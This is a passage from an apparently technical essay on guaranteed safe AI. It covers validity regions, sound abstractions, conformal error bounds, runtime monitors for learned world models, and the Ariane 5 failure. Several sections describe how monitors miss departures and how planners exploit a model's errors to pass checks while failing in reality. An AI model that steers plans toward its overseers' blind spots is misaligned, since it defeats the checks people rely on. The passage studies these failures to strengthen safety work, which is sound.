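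Monitoring makes sense if the guarantee is conditional, since monitoring checks whether the condition holds. But anyone who reads only the name "guaranteed safe AI" won't see that there is a condition. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, calls the name a misnomer if the approach is meant as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

Ammann considers the approach better suited to electrical grids and supply chains than to chatbots, and intends it for AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. With that second limit, Ammann concedes the omitted-variable argument for more capable systems. If such a system discovered a physical effect unknown to the modellers, it could produce a plan that passes every check in the model and still causes harm. With less capable systems, any harm from an omission is more likely to be accidental,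 as it was with the impurity, and engineers can reduce that risk by collecting more varied evidence.

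## First dispute: what can vouch for a declared region

In the Lean version of the vessel's validity statement, the evidence is the text "trial log 17", which Lean can't check. The four views disagree about how much better the evidence could be. Evidence might come from a more detailed model, measurements, or the judgement of an expert or an AI system, and a program can check a different part of the claim for each source.

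### Proof against a more detailed model

If engineers have a more detailed model of the vessel, they can try to prove that the simple model agrees with it throughout the region. Dalrymple and colleagues define the required relationship, sound abstraction, in a footnote. Let f be one step of the detailed model, on states X, and g one step of the simple model, on states A. A relation a links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The simple model is a sound abstraction if

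f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and the engineers translate the result. On the right, they translate the starting state and the simple model takes the step. The footnote defines this for models with probabilities. The vessel's draughts have none, so for the vessel ⪯ means that the right side allows every outcome that the left side can produce.

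Suppose the simple model records only whole degrees, rounded down. A cooling step takes a vessel at 58.0 °C to between 55.0 and 57.0 °C, and one at 58.9 °C to between 55.9 and 57.9 °C. The simple model records both vessels as 58, so it has to allow 55, 56 and 57 as the next value. If it allowed only 56 and 57, a proof of safety in the simple model might not hold in the detailed one.

The same condition can show where a model is valid. Suppose a chemist writes a detailed model that includes the reaction above 60 °C. The engineers' equation, with its error bound of 1 degree, is a sound abstraction of the chemist's model from 20 to 60 °C. It is not sound at 60.1 °C, where a cooling step in the chemist's model warms the vessel by 1 to 3 degrees and the equation allows only cooling. A verifier can prove both facts, so the claim that the equation is valid in the declared region becomes a theorem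 about the two models.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, automate such proofs for models that consist of differential equations. They replace a complicated equation with a neural network that is easier to analyse, and prove how far apart the two can be. The detailed model is ẋ = f(x) + d, where x stays in a bounded region X and the disturbance d has a size of at most δ. The network N must satisfy

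‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every x in X.

The simple model is then ẋ = N(x) + d, with disturbances d of size up to ε. It is sound because the detailed model's rate of change differs from N(x) by at most ε, with up to ε − δ from the approximation and up to δ from the disturbance. Every path of the detailed model is therefore also a path of the simple one, so if the simple model is safe, the detailed model is too. The detailed model can be safe even if the simple one is not, since the simple model also allows paths that the detailed one does not.

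The search for the network works like FOSSIL's search for barrier certificates. A learner trains the network on sample points, and a solver searches all of X for points where the error is too large and returns them to the learner as counterexamples. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the bound holds at every point in X, including those nobody sampled.

Abate and colleagues verified all six of their test models this way, in 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow\*, an established tool, verified only two of the six, although it was faster on both. So far, the method works only for models with few variables, mainly because the solver's task quickly becomes too hard. A follow-up, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), adds simpler and more complex types of network, so engineers can choose between speed and precision.

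A neural abstraction comes with a region X and an error bound ε, and a program has checked both. But a path is defined as staying in X, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that leaves. X works like an evolution domain, and the engineers still have to prove that the system stays inside it.

The solver also needs f as a formula, and nobody has a formula for the real vessel. If an impurity lowers the reaction's starting temperature to 50 °C but the chemist's model still has it at 60 °C, the solver still certifies the same region. The accuracy of the detailed model has to be established in some other way.

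The proof can still be progress, because the detailed model may have better evidence behind it. Many laboratories may have measured the reaction, whereas the vessel has a single trial log. The type of model also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit validity assumptions, while a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises.

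### What a set of measurements guarantees

Conformance testing compares the model with the real vessel. Engineers start both at the same temperature, apply the same actions, and check whether the results agree to within the error bound. Suppose they choose the trials at random from the conditions in which the vessel will operate. If the model failed in a share p of such trials, the probability of n passes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 299, that is just under 5 per cent. So if all 299 trials pass, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails in less than 1 per cent of such trials. To show with the same confidence that it fails in less than one in a million, they would need about three million trials, all of which pass.

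Conformal prediction calculates the error bound from the data. The engineers measure the model's error in n trials, sort the errors by size and choose an acceptable chance of failure, α. Their bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method guarantees that the error in the next trial is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

It requires the n trials and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1).

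With 99 trials and α at 5 per cent, k is 95, and the bound is the 95th smallest error. With 19 trials, k is 19, and the bound is the largest error. With 18 trials, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so the method gives no bound. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9,999 trials for an α of one in 10,000.

The engineers don't need to know why the model is wrong. If an unidentified reaction affects future steps as often as it affected the trials, the bound allows for it. But the guarantee holds only on average across conditions. Every error that exceeds the bound could occur above 57 °C, the most dangerous part of the region, and the guarantee would still hold as long as such errors were rare overall.

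Steps within one run are also not exchangeable in general, since each temperature depends on the previous one. The engineers can avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one trial and recording its largest error. If a run lasts a week, 19 runs take more than four months and give a bound that may fail in 5 per cent of runs. Reducing that failure rate to 1 per cent takes 99 runs, or almost two years.

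A program can recompute the ranking and the bound from the log. It can't establish that future runs will resemble the logged ones.

### When the controller changes

A new controller is one of the most likely causes of a break in that resemblance. Suppose the model's error exceeds its bound in 1 per cent of logged steps, all between 56 and 57 °C. The old controller spent 2 per cent of its steps in that range, so the error exceeded the bound in half of them. If a new controller spends half of its steps there, the error will exceed the bound in about 25 per cent of all steps, although neither the vessel nor the model has changed.

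In general, if the new controller produces no combination of state and action more than c times as often as the old one, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of c. Here c is about 25. If the new controller reaches states that the old one never did, no such c exists, so the log gives no upper limit on the failure rate. For example, with a switching temperature of 55 °C, the highest temperature in the vessel's log is 57 °C, but raising the setting to 58 °C would let the vessel warm to almost 60 °C.

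A new controller may also steer the system into states where the model is wrong. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a planner's search determines which parts of a learned model matter most, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the vessel produces more at higher temperatures, a planner that uses the engineers' equation is likely to run it hot, because the equation predicts that cooling always works.

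A bound that a solver has certified against a finer model avoids this problem inside its region, because it holds at every point there, however often a controller visits that point.

For measured bounds, the validity statement's list of policies offers some protection, and the engineers can extend the list gradually. Raising the switching temperature from 55 to 56 °C exposes the vessel to only one new degree, and the strong backup cooler can stand by. However, going from 55 to 58 °C would take more than a year, because each new setting needs 19 week-long runs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention adversarial testing and simulations with randomly varied conditions as ways to get empirical bounds that rely on weaker assumptions.

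### Learning a region from data

Engineers who build automated cars and aircraft use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system should work safely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, treats this domain as a certified set of states, where leaving the set invalidates all the guarantees that depend on it. The set can reflect rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed to at certain hours.

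Writing such a domain by hand is often impractical. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that developers mostly use machine learning because nobody can specify the domain well.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore construct it from recorded conditions. Each recorded point i gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into a single score:

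α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

A condition x belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out data, so that a new condition from the same source has at most a chosen probability of falling outside the domain.

This guarantee limits how often the method rejects familiar conditions, but not how often it accepts dangerous ones. A domain that contained every possible condition would satisfy it. The domain stays small because the functions are narrow where the data are sparse.

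Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an experimental collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose intended domain they already knew. They allowed the method to reject 10 per cent of familiar conditions. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions it accepted were in the known domain. But for the part of the system that handles vertical manoeuvres, it accepted only 59 per cent of the test conditions in that domain, and for the horizontal part only 46 per cent, because the recordings missed large areas of the domain.

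In another test, the researchers removed a zone from the data. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points in that zone. The new method accepted 4 per cent, and about half a per cent once they marked the zone as excluded. Separate limits for each variable, as in the FMI standard, enclose at least as much as the convex hull, so they would do no better.

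Christensen and colleagues warn that the result shows where data are dense and does not establish that operation there is safe. If the vessel's log included a runaway at 62 °C, those readings would count as part of the domain unless somebody had labelled them. The researchers have not tested what happens when conditions change between development and use.

### Regions that sensors can check

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) use simulations to learn regions that depend only on quantities available and reliable at run time.

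Torfah and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there. They ran 500 simulations and trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions, to predict a few steps ahead when the aircraft would stray. The tree's inputs were the weather, the time of day and the starting position. They left out the camera images because the network might be misreading them.

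The resulting monitor mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. Yet in many simulations the aircraft still strayed from the centre about 1,000 feet down the runway, where long black skid marks covered the white line. The monitor had no information about skid marks, so the researchers added them to its inputs. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps over skid marks and switched to a simulated human pilot, who steered the aircraft back to the centre.

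The first region was wrong because of an omitted variable. The researchers could find and fix the omission because the simulator included skid marks and the failures kept happening at the same place. An impurity that no simulator includes would be much harder to find.

A decision tree is easy for a program to evaluate and for a person to read, but its guarantee is statistical. With enough simulations, the learned monitor is very likely to be right about most situations, provided that each kind of situation occurs about as often in use as in the simulator. Torfah and colleagues weighted missed dangers more heavily than false alarms in training, which reduced missed dangers but increased false alarms.

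Learned domains of this kind show when there is still time to act, not where the model's predictions hold, so they can't simply replace the region D in a safety proof. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, restates the formal definition that the same group later used. A history of observations belongs to the domain if every run of the system that fits it will satisfy the specification for the next d steps. Suppose d is 5 and the specification is that the vessel stays below 90 °C. A vessel at 70 °C can warm to at most 85 °C in five steps, so it belongs to the domain, even though the model is wrong at 70 °C and the vessel will explode without intervention.

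Cluitmans trained such trees on three simulated scenarios in which a car had to avoid a parked one. The trees worked well in the simple scenario, but in the more complex ones they fitted the training data too closely and raised far more alarms than there were violations.

### Regions declared by an expert or an AI system

If the only evidence for a declared region is someone's judgement, a program can check little more than whether the statement is well formed. Experts often find such statements hard to write. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), five practitioners reported difficulty defining what a monitor for a machine-learning model should measure. An AI system could write many statements with little effort, but it might make mistakes that a program checking only their form would miss.

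Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) studied this gap for world models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and sent each model the same request three times per game, which produced 135 world models. The researchers had also written a reference model of each game, with its players, states, actions and probabilities.

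A mechanical audit tested whether each of the 135 models ran, whether its probabilities added up to 1 and whether its parts were consistent, and 134 passed. The researchers then compared the structure of these models with the references up to three moves from the start, ignoring the names the language models had chosen, and found that only 28 matched exactly.

The generated models' mean F1 score, which measures partial agreement with the reference, was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 combines coverage, the share of the reference's structure that a generated model reproduces, with precision, the share of the generated structure that the reference supports.

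| Language model | Mean coverage | Mean precision | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 |

The most common problem was added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the description had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. An automated checklist of expected content passed all 135 models, so it missed these differences too.

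The scores probably make the language models look worse than they are. The comparison penalises a formal version that is more detailed than the reference, even if the extra detail is correct. Results varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games have several reasonable formal versions. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' reasoning.

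The study did not test validity statements, but a similar gap seems likely. A language model can easily fill in the five fields of the Lean structure in a way that Lean accepts. Leaving out a condition would be a worse error than adding an unnecessary one, because it makes the region too wide rather than just smaller. In the study's open-ended scenarios, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left out structure that the researchers expected. A chemical plant is more like those scenarios than like a game with fixed rules.

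Asking a language model only once would be unwise, because all three attempts matched the reference for just 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game. Engineers could collect several proposed regions and keep only their overlap. If the proposals are 20 to 60 °C, 20 to 52 °C and 15 to 58 °C, the overlap is 20 to 52 °C. The overlap lies inside every proposal, so it is safe to use if at least one of them is right. This approach fails if all the proposals leave out the same thing.

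### What would change minds

Engineers who want to declare a region and prove that the system stays inside it can use all of this evidence, but certified bounds against finer models help them most because those bounds hold at every point. Their position would be weaker if declared regions proved unreliable in practice. Researchers could test this by running trials with new controllers inside the regions of many published validity statements and checking whether the errors stay within the stated bounds.

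People who would rather state uncertainty than draw a boundary can use measured errors to decide how wide the predictions should be at each temperature. But they have no measured errors for temperatures that no log covers. If learned models reliably gave wide predictions there, even when a planner was searching for their weak points, a separate boundary would add little. Engineers would still need one if the predictions stayed narrow and wrong.

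TaxiNet provides evidence both for and against monitoring. The aircraft strayed in conditions that nobody had excluded beforehand, but the first monitor missed the skid marks too. There would be less reason to rely on monitors if regions certified before operation held up so well that justified alarms almost never occurred.

Sceptics can point out that the finer model and the assumption of exchangeability are both claims about the world that no program has proved. No experiment could refute that, but one could test their doubts about the practical value of validity statements. Researchers could describe real plants to AI systems and human experts, withhold what is known about each plant's limits, and count how often the declared regions leave out something like the impurity. If such omissions were very rare, the only remaining objection would be the lack of certainty.

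## Second dispute: whether a departure is noticed in time

A runtime monitor protects people only if its warning leaves time to act. Suppose the vessel is at 61 °C, where the omitted reaction warms the liquid by up to 3 degrees a step even though the controller is cooling it. If the backup cooler takes over after 9 steps, the liquid is at most 88 °C, and the cooler can still bring it down. After 10 steps, the liquid may be at 91 °C, which is hot enough to cause harm.

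Let s be the distance to harm when the model stops holding, r the highest speed at which the system can approach harm, and n the number of steps until the backup takes over. Let b be the distance the system still covers before the backup turns it around. The backup prevents harm if

rn + b < s.

For the vessel, s is 29 and r is 3. The cooler works immediately, so b is 0 and n can be at most 9. If the cooler needed two steps to start, b would be 6 and n could be at most 7. The delay n also includes the time that sensors and computers need. If the thermometer lags 10 steps behind the liquid, the vessel may already be at 91 °C when the display shows 61 °C.

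Engineers can apply this rule only if they know r, which describes the system after its model has failed. Someone who has never heard of the reaction can't know that the limit is 3 degrees a step. The backup's model allows for the surroundings adding as much as 7 degrees a step, and the main controller removes 2, which gives an r of 5. That model is also valid only up to 80 °C, so the backup has to take over before the system gets that hot. With these figures, the engineers can count on 3 steps instead of 9.

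The speed may also increase. If the temperature rose by 1 degree in the first step, 2 in the next, then 4 and so on, the vessel would be at 76 °C after four steps and 92 °C after five. Doubling the distance to harm would then add only one step, whereas at a constant speed it would double the time available.

### Waiting for better evidence

With an accurate thermometer, nine steps would probably be ample, because the monitor derived from the vessel's proof detects the reaction after one. But sensors are noisy, and a monitor that reacts to every odd reading will stop the plant unnecessarily. Suppose random errors make 1 check in 1,000 fail while the model is accurate. That causes about ten false alarms in 10,000 steps, which is roughly a week. If the errors are independent, waiting for two failed checks in a row reduces this to about one false alarm in a hundred weeks, but delays detection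 by one step.

Most of the recent tests of this trade-off involve robots with learned world models. A neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. A safety filter uses these predictions to check the robot's next action. If the action seems to lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safer action.

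### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A filter can try to keep the robot away from states where its model is unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to make the same prediction. Strong disagreement among the networks suggests that the training data contained little like the current state and action. Their filter, UNISafe, counts a transition with strong disagreement as a failure and plans ahead to avoid it, much as a specification can count leaving the validity region as a failure.

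In their main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They compared filters from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a measure that also reacts to random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

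UNISafe halved the failures, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions and left more tasks unfinished. The version that reacted to noise had slightly fewer failures than a robot with no filter, but it also completed fewer tasks.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement by conformal prediction. They prove a limit on how often the filter flags transitions like those in its calibration data, but they prove nothing about how many dangerous transitions it misses. They also point out that a model can be wrong about familiar transitions. How well the filter detects danger depends heavily on the threshold. In a simpler simulation with a car, it recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but only 43 per cent with a threshold 0.3 higher.

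Disagreement can also fade while the prediction error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had a widely used type of world model predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even though the predicted body positions kept drifting from the true ones. The predicted paths had moved back towards familiar states that the simulator never reached. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

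Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found three warning signals that need no labelled failures. One is the variation among repeated predictions from the same starting point. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the quality of the model's predictions was about 0.8 in absolute value, and errors were concentrated where data were sparse.

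The two results are compatible. Hansen and Wang used recorded sequences of 24 frames from tasks the model had trained on, whereas Berger and colleagues let a controller act on the model's predictions for longer. When Berger and colleagues gave the model a new camera image at every step, its predictions became more accurate again. Disagreement is therefore more useful as a warning about the next step than about the end of a long plan.

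### Comparing predictions with observations

Even for the next step, all the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone that was absent from the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score was about the same inside the zone as outside, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its caution by checking the safety estimates for consistency. It also failed, because the estimates were consistent with the same wrong model.

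Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's error directly. At every step it does the following:

1. It compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image.
2. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the model's next prediction. The radius grows after large errors, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It finds the least safe state within that radius, and intervenes if the safety value there is too low.

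In the slippery zone the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal then had a simulated arm put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When they disturbed the model by changing the length of its time steps or giving it old images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under these disturbances, although it too left more tasks unfinished than before.

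They tested four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures for a total of 480 runs. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter.

Their theorem limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the probability is at least 75 per cent that this happens in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62 per cent. All of those steps could come just before an accident, so the theorem does not guarantee the measured fall in failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ.

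The filter corrects the predicted state, but its safety values still come from the original model. In the vessel engineers' model, cooling always works, so every temperature below 90 °C looks safe. The reaction makes the model's predictions wrong by 3 to 5 degrees. With a radius of 5 degrees, the filter would intervene at 87 °C, because the model predicts 85 °C for the next step, which makes the worst case 90 °C. The strong backup cooler could still reverse the rise, but a cooler that needed two steps to start would be too late.

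*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to robots that commit to 50 actions, or five seconds of movement, at a time. A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show. If the images differ too much from the prediction, the robot rewrites its remaining actions, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

In simulated household tasks with deliberate disturbances, 77.9 per cent of the disturbances led to an alarm and a new plan while recovery was still possible. A version that ignored the robot's actions when predicting the images reached 48.6 per cent. Some waiting to combine evidence over several steps helped, since judging each image on its own reduced the full system's figure to 66.1 per cent.

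The full system raised a false alarm in 4.8 per cent of successful runs. Liu and colleagues prove a 5 per cent limit for new runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it covers only the first unnecessary intervention. Interventions turned 2.1 per cent of otherwise successful undisturbed runs into failures, so not every false alarm ruined the task. Timely alarms didn't guarantee success, since the robot completed only 47.6 per cent of the disturbed tasks.

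### Late alarms and the price of false ones

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how late an alarm can be. They saved the complete state of simulated robots every 8 or 10 steps and restarted many times from each saved state. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate gave the robot at least an even chance of completing its task.

In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 included a state from which the robot could have recovered by carrying on. This rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed manoeuvre, in which it paused, put down any object it held and backed away. The other 32 runs had no recoverable state with either response, so even an immediate alarm would probably not have saved them. The right response also depended on the robot, as the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely for one that had been deliberately weakened.

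When the robot carried on, every real monitor tested gave its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the cases that could be compared. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar problem with an older detector, which was late in three of four settings. In one of them, the average delay was 27 per cent of the run's length. The paper's new detector gave its alarms slightly before the failures began.

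Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and restarting the robot does more good than harm. A correct alarm cuts short a run that would fail, but a false alarm wastes a good one. In their two main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would only break even if it raised false alarms in 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of good runs. A real monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had an actual rate of about 7 per cent, and its break-even rate was about 1 per cent or less. No real monitor clearly did better in these tests than never intervening.

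Those figures apply to failures that only waste time. Let p be the share of runs in which the model fails dangerously, d the share of these that an alarm catches in time, H the cost of harm and C the cost of a false alarm. Monitoring is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate in good runs is below

pdH / ((1 − p)C).

Suppose the reaction starts in one run in 10,000, the monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases, and a false alarm wastes one batch. If an explosion costs as much as 100 batches, the monitor is worth having only if it raises false alarms in fewer than 0.9 per cent of runs. If an explosion costs as much as 10,000 batches, that limit rises to 90 per cent, so the monitor can be worth having even if it raises false alarms in most runs.

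The calculation assumes that the backup works when the monitor triggers it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a fault in a sensor, model or clock shared by the monitor and the backup can disable both. Giving the vessel's backup its own thermometer would remove one such shared fault.

### Slow, delayed and irreversible harms

A slow departure can be noticed well in time if somebody measures the quantity that is getting worse. Suppose the reaction also produces an acid that thins the vessel's wall by 0.01 millimetres a day. The wall starts 10 millimetres thick and bursts at 4, after 600 days. If a gauge is accurate to within half a millimetre, two readings can differ by up to 1 millimetre through error alone, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the readings drop by more than that. With daily readings, the alarm is certain to be raised soon after day 200. But if the plant has only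 a thermometer, every check can pass until the wall bursts.

In other cases the damage happens long before anyone can measure it. Suppose the reaction leaves a poison in the product that makes people ill after twelve weeks, and the plant ships 100 batches a week. By the time the first patient falls ill, 1,200 batches have left the plant. A faster monitor on the vessel wouldn't help. Testing each batch for the poison would help, but only if someone suspected that poison.

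The engineers could also ship one batch and wait twelve weeks before shipping more. This limits the harm even if no one knows its cause, but the delay is long. It works only if the first batch can't do unacceptable damage by itself. It would not work if an AI system released a self-spreading virus, for example, because the harm would not stay limited to the first release.

A warning about an irreversible action is useful only if it comes before the action. No measurement can show the result by then, so the warning has to come from a prediction. Protection therefore depends again on a model whose limits someone has established in advance, or on a rule that forbids the action. Monitoring can still help indirectly if the same model makes other predictions that people can safely check first.

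### Plans that exploit the model's errors

In the cases discussed so far, the vessel leaves the model's validity region by accident. An AI system that plans with the model can steer the vessel out of that region systematically, because its search favours plans that the model overrates, and a longer search finds more of them.

A model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about the plan that the system chooses. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the system picks the best-looking of 10 plans, the model overestimates that plan by 1.5 degrees on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 3.2 degrees.

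Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this in published world models. In each round, their planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results and used them to generate similar sequences for the next round. In a task where an agent had to get through a door in a wall, they carried out the current plan after every round. The plan succeeded in 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the model predicted ever better results.

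They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent, and it was zero in two of them.

The model's output gave almost no warning of failure. In all 82 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare a successful earlier plan with a failed later one, the model ranked the failed one higher. The predicted final states of the failed plans nearly always lay as close to the training data as real images do. Most of these predictions would therefore fall inside a validity region learned from data, even though the real system goes elsewhere.

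Restricting the plans to actions within the range of the training data wasn't enough. In the task with the wall, the planner still lost 37 per cent of the problems it had solved, down from 52 per cent. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the restriction made no difference, because the failures came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

Tian and colleagues repaired the planner by adding a small network that estimates which movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If this estimate differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a worse score. In the task with the wall, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent, and planning took at most 3.1 per cent longer in any of their tests. The improvement comes with no guarantee, and a more powerful search might find plans that score well only because both networks are wrong about them.

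Another remedy is to retrain the model on the states that the planner steers toward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and adding them to the training data, which extends the range of states where the model is reliable. For the vessel, this would mean trying out the planner's hottest schedules, which is acceptable in a good simulator or a small laboratory vessel but not in the plant.

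A planner can also shorten the time available for a warning. The speed r in the rule must be the highest speed that any plan could produce, not the highest engineers have seen in normal operation. A system that searches widely may find the fastest route out of the region because the model predicts a high reward outside it.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

For plants like the vessel, with few variables and good sensors, engineers can test the monitor directly. They could use an extra heater to imitate an unknown reaction at different strengths and temperatures, and record the longest delay before the backup takes over. If that delay stays well below the limit in the rule, monitoring is sound protection against departures up to the tested speed. Someone still has to justify the assumption that no real departure would be faster.

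Robots with learned models need trials on real hardware, with disturbances chosen by people who did not design the monitor. The important result is the share of disturbances that the monitor catches while the robot can still recover, at a stated rate of false alarms. A monitor that catches 78 per cent in time is useful for a household robot that might drop a cup, but far from adequate for a robot that could kill someone, unless other safeguards catch most of the rest.

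Developers of planning systems can run Tian and colleagues' test with much larger searches, in a simulator more accurate than the planner's own model. If success kept rising across many tasks as searches grew longer, there would be little reason to fear that better planners exploit a model's errors. If success fell, developers would need new evidence that the model is still valid each time planning ability increased.

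Researchers need historical evidence about slow and delayed harms. They could collect past cases, such as drugs with late side effects, and check whether any quantity that people could have measured at the time changed before the damage was done. Monitoring more quantities would be worth the expense where such early signs were common, but where they were rare, people would have to rely on proofs, prohibitions and small first steps.

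## Third dispute: what has happened when verified systems met excluded conditions

Nobody has yet run most of the tests that could settle the first two disputes. But engineers outside AI have relied on proofs and declared limits for decades, and some of their systems have met conditions that the proofs left out. These cases give some evidence about where the resulting failures come from and whether a machine-checkable statement would have prevented them.

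### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, broke up and exploded. Engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its software included a function that aligns the system before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

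The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. The alignment function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value was much higher than anyone had expected.
2. The program tried to convert this value into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
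3. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

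The engineers had looked for this type of error. They found seven variables that might cause it and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

In effect, the engineers had a validity region and an informal argument that the system would stay inside it, but the argument held only for Ariane 4's trajectory. The inquiry board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no program could have checked the trajectory against the region. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real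 units. The board concluded that every mission-critical device should come with a "declaration of limitation", which would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

### The dispute over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the reuse of a module that had no precise specification. They proposed adding a precondition to the code, a condition that must hold whenever another part of the program calls the conversion:

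`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the condition. More importantly, any competent review team would have checked every call against it and found that Ariane 5 violated it. They did not expect the check to run during the flight, because the computer had too little spare capacity. A check in flight might not have helped anyway, since a failed check causes an error and the specification required a shutdown after any error.

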